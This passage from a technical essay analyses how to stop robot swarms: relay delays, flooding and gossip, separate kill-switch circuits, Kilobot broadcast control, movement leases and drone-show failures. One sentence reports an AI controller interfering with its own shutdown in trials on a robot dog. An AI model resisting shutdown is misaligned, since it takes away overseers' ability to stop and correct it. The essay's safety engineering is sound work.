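Five hops reach 91 robots and six reach 127, so a compact cluster of 100 needs six hops, or 0.6 seconds. On a flat surface, the number of robots reached grows only with the square of the distance. Mathews and colleagues approximate the longest path in such a cluster as log₂ of the number of robots, which assumes that each extra hop doubles the number reached. This works well enough for 100 robots but greatly underestimates the longest path in large groups.

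| Robots | Chain, brain at one end | Compact cluster, counted by rings | Compact cluster, log₂ approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| 100 | 9.9 s | 0.6 s | 0.7 s |
| 1,000 | 99.9 s | 1.8 s | 1.0 s |
| 10,000 | 16.7 min | 5.8 s | 1.3 s |

For drones flying at 8 metres per second, the relay lengthens the stopping distance by up to 4.8 metres in the compact cluster and 79 metres in the chain.

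Robots that are joined together can either all stop at once or each stop when the order reaches them. When the relay delay is significant, the robots of Mathews and colleagues hold a movement command until it has had time to reach the whole body, so that they all act together. Holding a stop order in this way would prevent halted robots from dragging against ones still driving. But in the 100-robot chain, robots next to the brain would keep moving for almost ten seconds after receiving the order. If the joints can take the strain, it seems better for each robot to halt as soon as the order arrives.

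### Flooding and gossip

A flat swarm can relay an order by flooding. Each robot repeats a new message once and ignores later copies, which it recognises by the message's number. Flooding an order through 100 robots takes about 100 transmissions. If the network is connected and no message is lost, the order reaches every robot. The sender does not need to find a controlling robot, and a dead robot blocks the order only if it was the sole link between two parts of the swarm.

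Message loss breaks that guarantee because each robot sends the order only once. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports that robots on one mesh network received only about 60% of the messages they should have. At that rate, if losses are independent, a robot with six neighbours that all repeat the order misses every copy about 0.4% of the time. Among 100 such robots, the chance that at least one misses the order is 34%. A robot at the edge of the swarm with a single neighbour misses it 40% of the time.

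In repeated gossip, each robot keeps sending the latest order it holds, so a robot that misses one copy can receive the next. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* calculates that five messages in a row give a 99% chance that at least one arrives. That is adequate for one link, but if each robot in a long chain made only five attempts, the order would have about a 36% chance of getting through all 99 hops.

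Gossip works better if the robots keep sending the order after five attempts. Cutting the chance of a miss on a single link to below one in a million takes 16 attempts, or 1.6 seconds at ten messages a second. If the robots stay in contact and some messages keep getting through, the order eventually reaches all of them. But gossip cannot guarantee a deadline, because any number of messages in a row can be lost.

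More repeats can also make delivery worse. *DCP and VarDis* (2024) compares flooding with VarDis, a protocol for spreading updates through a network of drones. In all but the smallest network, flooding delivered fewer updates when each drone sent a packet two or three times instead of once, because the extra copies lengthened the queues. VarDis, which has no such queues, was at or near its best with two repeats. A rare, short stop order adds little traffic, but it could get stuck behind other messages. The robots in *Hierarchies define the scalability of robot swarms* share messages by gossip in packets of up to 500 bytes, filled according to priority. A stop order should always have the highest priority in such a system.

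Flooding and gossip both rely on halted robots to pass the order on. If the second robot in a chain of 100 switched off its radio before repeating the order, the 98 robots behind it would keep moving. With flooding, a robot has to repeat the order before it shuts down its radio, and with gossip it has to keep the radio on.

### Partitions and fragments

Neither method can carry an order across a partition. A flood ends within seconds, so a group that comes back into range a minute later never receives the order. Gossip can deliver it when the groups meet again, but the separated robots may keep working until then.

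*Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes early tests in which a robot could go out of range just before a stop command arrived, and its motor controller would keep carrying out the last command it had received. In a swarm, a drone that misses the order may soon leave its halted neighbours behind. At 8 metres per second it covers 80 metres in ten seconds, about the distance at which reception began to degrade for Balázs and colleagues. Gossip at ten messages a second gives each neighbour about 100 chances to reach the drone in that time, compared with one under flooding.

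A swarm can also break up while every radio works. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, 24 people in virtual reality used a helper robot to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. Each agent moved towards the average position of the others within a fixed distance, matched their velocity and avoided crowding them. When the researchers weakened the pull towards neighbours, the swarm split into smaller groups. An agent that drifts beyond the fixed distance no longer responds to the others, so these rules don't bring it back. If real robots could exchange messages only over a similar distance, such a split would also keep a stop order from reaching every group.

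The helper used the centre of the flock to decide where to go. Even one stray agent could shift that centre, so the researchers left groups of fewer than three out of the calculation. This makes sense for herding, but an operator's display that used the same rule would leave out the robots most likely to have missed a stop order.

### Steering through a few members

An operator who cannot reach every robot might try to control the swarm through a few that respond. The herding study suggests that this can guide most of a group. Participants penned an average of 20 of the 25 agents in 90 seconds when they gave the helper commands such as "drive" and "flank left", and 10 when they steered it with a joystick. But the commands still left five agents outside on average, and "stop" halted only the helper.

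If the robots match velocities, halting a few of the swarm's own members would slow their neighbours. Suppose that ten times a second each robot closes a tenth of the gap between its own velocity and its neighbours' average. If all its neighbours have halted, a drone flying at 8 metres per second needs about 42 updates, or 4.2 seconds, to slow to 0.1 metres per second, and travels about 7 metres in that time. If only one of its six neighbours has halted and the other five match its speed, the first update slows it by less than 2%, and it may well fly out of the halted drone's range before slowing much further. Even after a drone has slowed, any other rule, such as heading for a target or avoiding a collision, can start it moving again.

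A control method that keeps the group together would at least reduce the number of strays. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, tested three ways for one person to steer simulated drones with a force-feedback device. The person could pilot one leader, pull several chosen drones towards a virtual point as if by elastic, or move the centre of the whole group. Meanwhile, the drones adjusted their positions to keep λ₂, a measure of connectivity, above a minimum. λ₂ is zero when the group is split and rises as links are added. If every link counts as one, three robots in a chain have a λ₂ of 1, and three in a triangle have a λ₂ of 3. In simulations with six quadcopters, the group stayed connected even though each drone had a limited field of view.

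A rule that keeps the drones connected helps a stop order spread, but it can also make them move. If the operator holds the leader still, the others may keep shifting whenever a link weakens. A halted drone therefore has to ignore the rule, even if a neighbour that missed the order is about to fly out of range.

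## Separate stop circuits and broadcast controllers

A relayed stop order depends on the robots' control programs to receive it, pass it on and obey it. But a program may have crashed with the motors running, or it may be working properly towards the wrong goal, as with the seven drones over Victoria Harbour that tried to continue their show while most of the swarm was coming down. An AI controller can also interfere with its own shutdown, as happened in 3 of 10 trials on a physical robot dog in Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*.

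In a separate stop circuit, the operator's order goes to a receiver that the task program does not control, and the receiver acts directly on the robot's power or brakes. Because the circuit only has to stop the robot, engineers can keep it simple and test it more thoroughly than a large control program. But the separation has to be fairly complete. The receiver helps little if it shares a battery with the main computer or relies on that computer to carry out the order.

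### The Army's drone kill switch

*Design and Implementation of a Wireless Kill-Switch System* (Marshall and Everson, 2019) describes a circuit of this kind for drone tests at the US Army Research Laboratory. The laboratory's rules required each drone to have its own safety observer and operator, with the operator ready to take over. A swarm would need too many people, an operator may not be able to tell which drone needs attention, and several drones may fail at once. The flight software had fail-safes, but a drone could still leave the test area. Marshall and Everson preferred a crash because a drone that flew away could hurt someone or be recovered by the wrong people.

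Each drone carries an "air unit" with its own battery, radio, small Arduino computer and relay (an electronically controlled switch). The relay switches the power to the flight controller, the computer that keeps the drone stable. When a kill command arrives, the Arduino opens the relay, the flight controller loses power and the drone crashes. The kill switch doesn't depend on the flight controller, so it should work even if that computer has frozen.

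The operator has a box with a numbered kill switch for each of eight drones, a kill-all switch and a revive-all switch. Kill-all overrides all the others. While a switch is on, the box repeats its command every 150 milliseconds, so a drone that misses one copy soon gets another. It polls each drone's air unit at the same rate, and a lamp for each unit shows whether it is responding. The lamp goes out after 15 unanswered polls, or a little over two seconds. A second lamp lights when the unit confirms a kill.

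Every message is a single byte, which leaves no room to authenticate the sender. The kill-all command is the same byte for any number of drones, so it would work unchanged for a collective of 100. Commands and replies for individual drones would have to change, because the numbering allows for only 15 drones.

A physical kill-all switch with one fixed function also removes the selection step that made the pilot's first command fail in Melbourne. It avoids pop-up warnings too. According to the ATSB, Australia's transport accident investigator, the control software could respond to a failed command with a warning that the pilot had to acknowledge before doing anything else.

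But with kill-all, an operator who cannot identify the one faulty drone has to crash all eight. The operator may well hesitate, and the ISO rules for emergency stops are meant to prevent such hesitation.

### What the tests covered

Marshall and Everson first tested all eight air units on a bench, with an indicator light in place of each relay. Commands took effect within a fraction of a second, even when the operator turned on several switches at once.

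They then took three units to an open field. In the first test, two units controlled lights 28 metres from the box, and the third controlled a real drone 7 metres away, which stayed on the ground with its rotors turning. In the second test, all three controlled lights, and a truck carried one of them up to 664 metres away. The kill command still took effect in a fraction of a second. The status signal dropped out several times, each for less than a few seconds, until the team adjusted the ground antenna.

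No drone flew in any of these tests. Marshall and Everson expected radio contact to be better in the air than along the ground, but recommended checking this before anyone relied on the system.

In the test with the real drone, the flight controller lost power almost at once, but the rotors kept spinning for about 2.5 seconds because the motor speed controllers had a separate power supply. Marshall and Everson thought this delay was probably acceptable for their purposes.

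The delay could matter a good deal in flight. A drone that kept moving at 8 metres per second would cover 20 metres in those 2.5 seconds. If its rotors then stopped at a height of 100 metres, it would fall for about 4.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance, and travel another 36 metres horizontally. The stop delay would be about 7 seconds, and the drone would hit the ground about 56 metres forward of its position when the operator acted. A relay in the motors' own supply would remove the first 2.5 seconds, but it would have to carry a much larger current.

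### Lost confirmations

The confirmations were less reliable than the commands. When the operator killed or revived all eight units at once, some lamps changed late, although the units had responded without noticeable delay. A command comes from one sender, but all eight units send their confirmations at nearly the same time, and the radio in the box might pick up only four of them, apparently at random.

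Each unit confirms again whenever it hears the repeated command, so the missing replies usually arrive soon. If each of the eight has an even chance of getting through in each cycle, the chance that the box has heard from all of them after ten cycles, or 1.5 seconds, is

(1 − 0.5^10)^8 ≈ 99%

If the same radio served 100 drones and only four replies got through in each cycle, the box would need about 226 cycles, or 34 seconds, to have a 99% chance of hearing from every drone. Until then, the operator could not tell a drone with a delayed confirmation from one that was still flying.

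A burst of replies could also have prevented the box from sending another kill command, because it uses one radio to send commands and receive replies. The radios could hold only twenty standard 19-byte messages, and if 21 arrived together, the radio crashed until someone switched it off and on again. Marshall and Everson reduced this risk by shortening the messages to one byte, and strongly recommended a different radio for more than eight units. Another remedy would be to give each robot its own time slot. With 10-millisecond slots, 100 robots could report within a second without their messages colliding.

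An operator can also receive a confirmation while the rotors are still turning. In the code that Marshall and Everson published, the air unit sends the confirmation immediately after signaling the relay to open, without measuring whether the relay has opened or the rotors have stopped. If the relay stuck closed, the lamp would indicate a kill while the drone kept flying. Even with a working relay, the confirmation could arrive more than two seconds before the rotors stopped. A sensor that measured the motors' current or rotation would give the operator better evidence.

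### When the stop circuit fails

The relay stays closed unless the Arduino opens it, so the drone keeps flying normally if the air unit's battery dies or its radio loses contact. This prevents a fault in the safety equipment from bringing down a healthy drone, but the kill switch cannot stop a drone with such a fault.

If each of 100 air units has a 0.1% chance of failing during a flight, there is a 9.5% chance that at least one drone will not respond to the operator's kill command. If the relay opened on failure, as in designs that halt on loss of signal, there would be a 9.5% chance that at least one drone would crash needlessly.

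The status lamps make the Army's choice easier to defend, because when a lamp goes out, the drone's ordinary controls probably still work and the operator can use them to land it. This safeguard fails if the flight controller has also failed, or if nobody notices one dark lamp among 100.

The relay's default position also affects how long a kill lasts. If an air unit restarts after a kill, its relay closes and the flight controller regains power. The box would soon kill the drone again if that drone's switch were still on. But Marshall and Everson advise operators to turn off each drone's kill switch after the confirmation, to reduce radio traffic, and the box would then send no further command. The flight controller starts up disarmed, so the drone should not take off by itself. A ground robot that began driving as soon as it had power would be more dangerous.

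Reviving a single drone creates a similar problem. The operator leaves the other kill switches on and turns on revive-all, which restores power to every drone. When the operator turns revive-all off, the box kills the others again. If a technician were working on one of those drones, its flight controller would briefly power back on.

All the air units also depend on one box on the ground, which runs on mains power. If the box failed, no drone would crash, but the operator would lose every kill switch at once. A second box with its own battery would remove this single point of failure.

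The radios can also form a mesh network, in which units pass messages to one another, though Marshall and Everson left this for future work. The air units could then relay a kill command to drones beyond the range of the box without depending on the task software.

### The Kilobot's overhead controller

A broadcast can also control a large group without a separate circuit in every robot. In *Kilobot*, Rubenstein, Ahler and colleagues (2013) present a robot 3.3 centimetres across, with about $14 worth of parts, that moves at roughly 1 centimetre per second by vibrating. They built 100 and planned a collective of 1,024. If finding and flipping each robot's on-off switch takes three seconds, one person needs 50 minutes to turn on 1,000 robots and another 50 to turn them off.

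Rubenstein and colleagues wanted every routine operation on their Kilobots to take the same time regardless of the number of robots. An infrared transmitter above the table sends messages to all the robots at once. The operator can use it to start, pause, stop or restart their programs, or to load a new one. Loading a program took 35 seconds for 100 robots. No robot has to pass the message on, so adding robots does not increase the relay delay.

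The transmitter can also put the robots to sleep, which replaces switching them off. A sleeping Kilobot shuts down most of its electronics for a minute, then wakes for 10 milliseconds to listen for a wake-up message. If it receives none, it sleeps for another minute. To reach all the robots, the transmitter repeats the wake-up message every 3 milliseconds for more than a minute, so about three copies fall within each robot's listening period.

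The whole group takes a few seconds to fall asleep and up to about a minute to wake. Rubenstein and colleagues designed this system to save power, and a sleeping robot can last more than three months on one charge. The system is also useful for stopping the group, because stopping is much faster than restarting and a robot that receives no signal stays asleep.

The Kilobot's weakness is that one microprocessor runs the task program, controls the motors and handles the operator's commands. The robot can load a new program only if the current one receives the command and switches to the loading routine. If a program froze with the motors on, the robot would probably not respond to a stop command either. The commands also share an infrared channel with the messages between robots. Sharing a channel is reasonable in a tiny laboratory robot that can do little harm, but a heavy or fast robot would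 need a separate receiver.

Rubenstein and colleagues based the Kilobot's hardware requirements on S-DASH, the method mentioned earlier in which surviving robots re-form a damaged shape at a smaller size. The Kilobot therefore combines hardware meant for self-healing with a stop command for the whole group. Its demonstrations covered other behaviours, such as foraging and moving towards light, but not a stop during a repair. If a few robots missed the sleep message while running S-DASH, they would presumably treat the sleeping ones as lost and start forming a smaller shape. The operator could repeat the message, since all the robots are on one table under the transmitter.

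Halted robots could show their status with coloured lights instead of sending confirmations that might be lost. Kilobots already show their battery charge this way. When the operator sends a command, each robot's light turns green if its charge is above 90%, blue from 40% to 90% and red below 40%. An overhead camera could read 100 lights in one picture without any radio traffic, though this would work best indoors.

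### Choosing the safe state

A reliable stop circuit can still put a robot in the wrong state. The Army's kill switch is close to a category 0 stop, which cuts power at once, so the drone falls. Marshall and Everson call this a "hard kill" and suggest developing a "soft kill" that would prevent the drone from flying on but still let it land under control.

A soft kill would be gentler but slower. At an assumed descent speed of 3 metres per second, a drone would take 33 seconds to land from 100 metres, compared with about 7 seconds for the hard kill. A soft kill would also need a working flight controller, which the kill switch was designed to work without. A small backup flight computer used only for landing might solve this, but it would add weight and another part that could fail.

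The Melbourne show's pilots had several ways to stop their drones. The table draws on the ATSB's account, and some of the drawbacks are inferences from it.

| Command | What the drone does | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loiter | Holds its position and height | Needs continuous power and can fail in strong wind |
| Land | Descends to the point directly below | May come down on water, people or another drone |
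| Return to launch | Flies back to its launch position | Collisions are likely if the whole swarm returns at once |
| Kill switch | Shuts off its motors and falls | Can injure anyone underneath |

Wind made it impossible for the drones in Melbourne to loiter, which seems the mildest of these options. The manufacturer's analysis found that drones ordered to hold position could not generate enough lift and sank into the harbour. Even in calm air, these drones can hover for about 26 minutes at most, so a complete stop still requires them to land.

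The kill switch was one of the programmable switches on a hand controller, which the crew first had to link to the drones they wanted to control. The copilot used the switch on one drone that had flown away. It presumably worked through the drone's own electronics, so it may not have been independent in the way the Army's relay is.

The drones could also shut off their motors automatically. A drone that crossed the geofence, a boundary set in the software, was meant to turn back, and its motors would stop if it stayed outside. At least 11 drones crossed the boundary that evening.

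An automatic stop like this depends on someone setting the boundary correctly. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, reported that the whole Orlando show was rotated by 7 degrees, which put the fence too close to the audience. The fence was also set to 5 metres instead of the company's standard 1 metre.

The safety of cutting a drone's motors depends largely on how much empty space the crew has kept around the show. The Melbourne operator's rules required a clear zone of about 24 metres for drones at a height of 30 metres, and 70 metres at 122 metres. The ATSB estimated that the crew had left only 47 to 54 metres between the geofence and a public jetty, and that the wind that evening could have required more than 100 metres. The operator has since added several go/no-go points to the launch sequence. If the crew stops the show at an early point, the drones are more likely to still be low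 and close to the launch site.

Modules that support other modules need a different safe state, because they must keep gripping after a stop. Cutting their power is safe only if their connectors and joints lock without it. The Truss Links described earlier partly meet this condition, since a link needs its motors to withdraw its magnets and would presumably stay attached if it suddenly lost power.

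The joints need strong brakes as well. Suppose five modules, each weighing 1 kilogram and 10 centimetres long, extend sideways from a wall in a straight line. The joint at the wall has to resist a torque of about 12.3 newton-metres, compared with 0.49 for a single module. The torque is 25 times as great because the weight is five times as great and its centre is five times as far from the wall. A brake tested on only one module could easily slip under that load.

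A module that is changing places when the stop order arrives may be attached by a single connector. It seems safer to let it finish connecting within a short time limit and then lock, as long as nobody is in its path.

### Holding position or cutting power

Some robots have two levels of stop. *NimbRo wins ANA Avatar XPRIZE Immersive Telepresence Competition* (Lenz, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) describes a remote-controlled robot that has two arms and a wheeled base and weighs about 140 kilograms. A wireless stop makes the arms and head hold their positions and cuts power to the wheels, so that people can push the robot out of the way. A second stop, on the robot itself, cuts battery power to everything, including the main computer.

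The operator controls the robot by wearing an exoskeleton attached to two more arms of the same make, which also have two levels of stop. At the first level, the motors hold the arms still, but the support crew can press buttons on the arms to move them by hand, which could help free the operator. At the second level, the arms lose power and mechanical brakes lock every joint so the arms don't drop.

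The first level is gentler, but Lenz and colleagues call it a software stop, and it may fail along with the software. The second is cruder but should still work when the computer has crashed. With both, the crew can try the gentler stop and use the cruder one if it fails.

The robot also recovers from faults automatically without overriding a deliberate stop. The arms' own safety systems can halt them, for example after a hard collision. A monitoring program then restarts them, but only if nobody has triggered the manual emergency stop. A self-repairing collective needs the same distinction between "failed" and "stopped by order" that this single robot makes. The robot's watchdog device needs the same check, because it reboots the main computer after a freeze and the robot resumes operation in less than a minute.

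A collective could use the two levels in sequence, first broadcasting an order to hold position and then cutting power to any robot that keeps moving. NimbRo's power cut requires someone to reach the robot, which is impossible with a drone in flight and slow with 100 robots on the ground. A collective would need a remote power cut, such as the Army's relay. For drones, the second level should be a forced landing where possible.

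The stop circuit could also move to the second level by itself if it had its own motion sensor. The drones that Balázs and colleagues simulated took about 2.3 seconds to stop after an order arrived, so a circuit for similar drones might wait three seconds. A shorter wait would bring down drones that were already braking, but a drone that ignored the order would travel 24 metres before the circuit acted.

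## Robots that halt when a signal or supply is withdrawn

A separate stop circuit such as the Army's kill switch still depends on a message reaching the robot, and a robot that doesn't receive it keeps running. With a permission signal, the operator's transmitter instead keeps sending a message that allows the robots to continue. Any robot that no longer receives this message halts, so the operator can stop the collective by ending the transmission.

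If robots are designed to halt when they lose a radio signal, a robot with a dead radio and working motors, the worst case for a stop order, halts within seconds of the fault. A group that drifts out of range also halts. The drawback is that robots halt even when only the radio link has failed and the operator wanted them to keep working.

### A permission that runs out

A lease is a permission with a time limit. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) introduced the idea for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A computer with a lease on a file may rely on its copy for a fixed time. Before changing the file, the server requests approval from every computer that holds a lease on it. If one of them has crashed or lost contact, the server waits for its lease to expire before making the change, because that computer is then no longer allowed to use its old copy.

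For a robot, the lease covers movement. A 2-second lease could work as follows:

1. Every half-second, the operator's console broadcasts a permission marked with the time of sending.
2. A robot that receives it sets a deadline two seconds after that time.
3. Each new permission moves the deadline half a second later.
4. To stop the collective, the operator makes the console go silent.
5. When the deadline passes, the robot brakes.

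The robot counts the deadline from when the permission was sent because a message can wait in a queue. If it counted from arrival, a permission that arrived three seconds late would keep it moving three seconds too long. This requires the robot's clock to roughly agree with the console's. A robot could avoid this requirement by requesting each permission and counting from its own request, but 100 robots would then send 200 requests a second, whereas a broadcast needs only two messages a second for the whole collective.

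If the timer and brakes work, the stop delay has an upper limit:

longest stop delay = lease length + clock error + braking time

The drones that Balázs and colleagues simulated took about 2.3 seconds to react and brake from 8 metres per second. With a 2-second lease and a clock error of 0.1 seconds, such a drone stops within 4.4 seconds and about 30 metres. The operator can then expect all the robots to have halted, without needing confirmation from any of them. The Army's box would need about half a minute to collect confirmations from 100 drones.

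The timer that halts a robot when its permission to move expires can still fail. If each robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a stuck timer, there is about a 1% chance that at least one of 100 robots keeps moving. A frozen control program might never check whether the deadline has passed, so the timer belongs in a separate circuit that checks the permissions itself.

Designers also have to decide what sends the permissions. If a brain robot generates them, the collective can carry on indefinitely without the operator. A console that sends them automatically would keep the robots running even after the operator had collapsed. Many trains have a pedal or button that the driver must hold down or press at intervals to keep the brakes off, and a console could have one too.

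### How often a lease ends by mistake

Suppose each robot misses 10% of the permissions, independently of one another. A 2-second lease then ends by mistake when the robot misses four in a row. The expected number of false stops per robot in an hour is

7,200 × 0.9 × 0.1^4 ≈ 0.65

The calculation is the same as for missed heartbeats, with 7,200 permissions sent in an hour, and gives about 65 false stops an hour across 100 robots.

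| Lease | Misses in a row that end it | False stops across 100 robots | Distance covered at 8 m/s during the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 4 | 65 an hour | 16 m |
| 3 s | 6 | One every 93 minutes | 24 m |
| 4 s | 8 | One every 6 days | 32 m |
| 5 s | 10 | One every 21 months | 40 m |

A 5-second lease makes false stops negligible, but it lets a cut-off robot run for three seconds longer than a 2-second lease does. Alternatively, if permissions are sent more often, at one every quarter-second, a 2-second lease causes a false stop about once every three days across the collective.

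The calculation assumes that the last permission arrives just in time, so a real lease should be slightly longer than a whole number of intervals. If the fourth permission always arrived too late, three misses would end a 2-second lease, and false stops would be ten times as common.

If stops latch, the operator has to reset the robot after every false one. At 30 seconds per reset, 65 false stops an hour would take up more than half the operator's time. If robots instead resume as soon as permission returns, one could start moving beside a person who had walked up to it. A reasonable compromise is to treat a short lapse as a pause and latch the stop after, say, a minute without permission. An operator who wants a latched stop immediately can send a stop order as well as withdrawing permission.

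Relaying permissions from robot to robot makes false stops much more common. If each hop loses 10% of the messages, only 53% get through six hops along a single route. At 100 milliseconds per hop, the relay also takes 0.6 seconds of the lease. A robot six hops out with a 5-second lease would stop falsely about nine times an hour. In a chain of 100 robots, a permission would expire about halfway along. Direct broadcast is better, and where it is impossible, the robots need several routes or a longer lease.

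### Losses that come together

These figures depend heavily on the assumption that losses are independent. Suppose instead that obstacles block each robot's link 10% of the time, in fades that last one second on average. The average loss rate is the same, but the misses come in runs. Each robot has 360 fades an hour, and if their lengths are exponentially distributed, 0.7% of them (e^(−5)) last more than five seconds. A 5-second lease then ends falsely at least 2.4 times an hour for each robot, or about 240 times an hour across the collective, instead of once in 21 months.

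A longer lease also helps less with these fades. Each extra second cuts the false stops by a factor of only 2.7, compared with 100 when losses were independent. Designers therefore need to measure how long the gaps in reception last where the robots will work, as well as the average loss rate.

Jamming can affect every robot at once. Six seconds of it would end every 5-second lease and halt the whole collective. That may be the right response, since nobody can command the robots while the jamming lasts, but it also lets anyone with a jammer stop them. Signing the permissions would prevent a stranger from issuing them, but not from blocking them.

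A backup transmitter on another frequency would reduce false stops, but it would also make a deliberate stop harder. The robot would keep moving as long as it received permission from either transmitter, so an operator would have to silence both to stop it. Adding a second receiver for stop orders does not create this problem, because either receiver can halt the robot.

### What no exchange of messages can guarantee

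Computer scientists have studied the limits of unreliable links since the 1970s through the two generals problem. Two generals on opposite hills will win only if they attack together, but the enemy may capture any messenger who crosses the valley between them. If one general proposes to attack at dawn and the other sends back agreement, the second general cannot know whether the reply arrived. The first general can confirm receiving it, but then cannot know whether the confirmation arrived.

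No number of confirmations solves this. Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed that both generals attack together, and take the shortest one that works. Its last message might not arrive. The general who sent it cannot tell whether it did, and so attacks either way. The other general must then attack even without receiving it. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption that this one was the shortest.

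An operator and a robot on an unreliable radio link face the two generals problem. They cannot both be certain that they agree on whether a stop is in force. A lease removes the need for this certainty by making the robot halt at a deadline unless it receives a renewal. If the operator sends no renewal, the operator can conclude after the deadline that the robot has halted, although the robot cannot tell whether the silence was deliberate. Unlike a general who attacks alone and loses the battle, a robot that halts alone may do little harm, and the lease is acceptable when that is the case.

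The designer must also choose whether a robot carries on or halts when a partition cuts it off from the operator, and no protocol can remove that choice. The robot receives nothing whether the operator has sent a stop order or wants it to keep working, so its program must respond the same way in both cases. If it carries on, it will sometimes disobey a stop order, and if it halts, it will sometimes abandon work the operator wanted done. The length of the lease determines how long the robot carries on before it halts.

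### The case for carrying on

Some designers want robots to start working independently when the signal stops. Zhou and Hunt group the triggers for facultative swarming, in which robots switch from central planning to local coordination, into three kinds: scarce resources, outside threats and lost structure. Lost structure includes losing the human operator to tiredness, distraction or a failed link to the ground station.

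In some missions, robots have good reason to keep working after they lose a signal. Robots that search a collapsed building or a cave are bound to pass out of radio range, and Zhou and Hunt treat this as an expected part of the work rather than a malfunction. A group that loses contact would stay together, continue its task and combine its findings with the central planner's when it came back into range. If these robots halted whenever the signal faded, they could explore little beyond the entrance, and an injured person might wait longer for help.

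Zhou and Hunt also consider places where robots may need to cut their radio links on purpose because an enemy could locate them by their signals. The robots could still receive a permission signal there, since they can listen without transmitting, but the operator's transmitter would be detectable.

Their rule for switching to local coordination compares two costs:

switch when J_C > J_D + h

Here J_C is the cost of central control, including a weighted penalty for each source of trouble. J_D is the cost of working by local rules, including the effort of later reconciling the robots' information with the planner's. The margin h keeps the robots from switching back and forth between the two. Neither cost includes a term for the operator losing the ability to stop the robots. A designer could add one, but a firm limit seems safer because enough trouble elsewhere could outweigh any finite penalty.

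The central planner makes this comparison because it is still in charge when the robots leave its control. If the link failed suddenly, the planner could not send the robots the result, so each robot would presumably need its own timer.

The return to central control raises a harder problem for stopping. If the planner only lacked computing power, it can signal when the robots should return to its control. If the robots have lost their operator or detected a possible attack, they use local evidence and agree among themselves before reconnecting. A stop order sent once the link is restored might therefore reach robots that do not yet accept anyone's authority. After a suspected attack, the robots must also re-establish trust in the command channel, which Zhou and Hunt call "itself a non-trivial problem".

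A long lease could meet much of the need for independent work. An operator could send a group into an empty mine with permission to work out of contact for 20 minutes, after which any robots that have not returned must halt. At 1 metre per second, they could travel up to 1.2 kilometres in that time. The operator must accept in advance that a stop order might not reach the group during those 20 minutes. In a street full of people, the same robots might get a 5-second lease.

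### Finishing, returning or landing

When its lease ends, a robot could complete a few actions that are more dangerous to interrupt than to finish, such as putting down a load or locking a half-closed connector, before it halts. Each action needs its own time limit, which adds to the stop delay. Allowing ten seconds to put down a load, for example, would raise the limit on the stop delay from 4.4 seconds to 14.4. "Finish the current task" would be too broad a rule in a self-repairing collective, because one repair can lead to another.

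A robot that returns towards the last place it had a signal gives the operator a chance to regain control. A wheeled robot can retrace a path that was clear a few minutes earlier and halt when it regains contact or reaches a time limit. But the return path may cross the area the operator is trying to clear. If a whole swarm turns back together, the robots may also collide, as the Melbourne drones probably would have.

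Landing ends the flight sooner but requires somewhere to land. Mejias and Roberts (2026), in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work*, point out that an aircraft cannot pull over. It has to identify possible landing places, choose the safest (which may not be the nearest) and reach it, perhaps with a fault or in bad weather. This takes working sensors and software, which a drone in trouble may no longer have.

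A fallback should not depend on the same part as the control system it replaces. According to the ATSB, electromagnetic interference disabled a drone's compass soon after take-off beside Sydney's Darling Harbour. The drone stopped responding to its pilot, accelerated to full speed and shattered a hotel window, and the flying glass slightly injured a guest. Nothing triggered the drone's automatic return function, which the compass failure had also disabled.

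### The Vivid Sydney failure

On the evening of 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a Vivid Sydney festival show in the same harbour. No injuries were reported. City Hub's *Fireworks Replace Drone Displays as Vivid Sydney Cancels Entire Drone Program* reports that 83 went into the water and others landed on nearby structures.

The clearest account of the drones' programming comes from their British operator, Skymagic. It told SBS News that an unexpected radio change had made the drones' positions less accurate (*The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*). Some drones responded with a fail-safe landing, while those that reached the geofence shut down and fell into the water. Tests, rehearsals and checks just before take-off had not revealed the problem. DroneXL (2026) adds that the change came after take-off and that Skymagic said the interference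 was not deliberate.

This establishes how the drones responded to losing accurate positioning. Skymagic's account does not cover how they would have behaved if they had lost only the command link to their pilots. The ATSB (2026) opened an investigation and classified the accident partly as a "Datalink" occurrence, a category for problems with a drone's radio link. It had published no findings at that stage and expected to finish in the last quarter of 2026, so the interference explanation rests on the company's account.

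Show drones need accurate positions because they fly close together. According to the ATSB, the drones in the Melbourne show flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. Satellite positioning alone can be wrong by several metres, so a fixed receiver on the ground supplied corrections that reduced the error to centimetres. If the Sydney drones worked in a similar way, a drone with poor positioning could not safely stay in formation or hover among its neighbours. Landing was probably the better choice, even though it meant losing drones in the harbour.

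The corrections in such a system resemble a permission signal, since a drone that loses them must soon stop flying. As in Melbourne, so many losses at once are very unlikely to have been independent.

Poor positioning can also affect where a drone comes down and whether it detects the geofence in time. A festival spokesperson told SBS News that, as far as they knew, no drone had landed outside the exclusion zone. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* (2026) quotes a witness who said one fell within metres of people. Both accounts may be true if spectators were standing close to the edge of the zone.

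An earlier accident shows how an automatic stop can work and still leave people at risk. The AAIB, Britain's air accident investigator, reports that during a show of 540 drones, vibration, possibly from a worn motor, gave one drone a false height estimate. Its software calculated that it was sinking, so it climbed. At 196 metres it was outside its geofence and its motors cut out automatically. It landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the cleared area.

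### Robots that carry no energy of their own

An operator can also stop some robots by cutting off the energy that moves them. The robot needs no receiver or timer for this. The method is most practical for very small robots, because they have little room for a battery. A robot one-tenth as long has a hundredth of the surface area and a thousandth of the space for a battery and computer. If the power it needs scales with its surface area, its battery lasts a tenth as long.

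*Controlling swarms of robots with global inputs* (Becker, 2016) describes several kinds of tiny robots that operators drive from outside. Scratch-drive robots, which measure 60 by 250 micrometres, move when the voltage across the surface beneath them changes. Nanocars are single molecules with wheels and a light-powered motor, and a batch the size of an aspirin tablet contains about 4 × 10^19. Switching off the light cuts the power to all of them at once. No order has to travel from one nanocar to the next, so adding more does not lengthen the stop delay.

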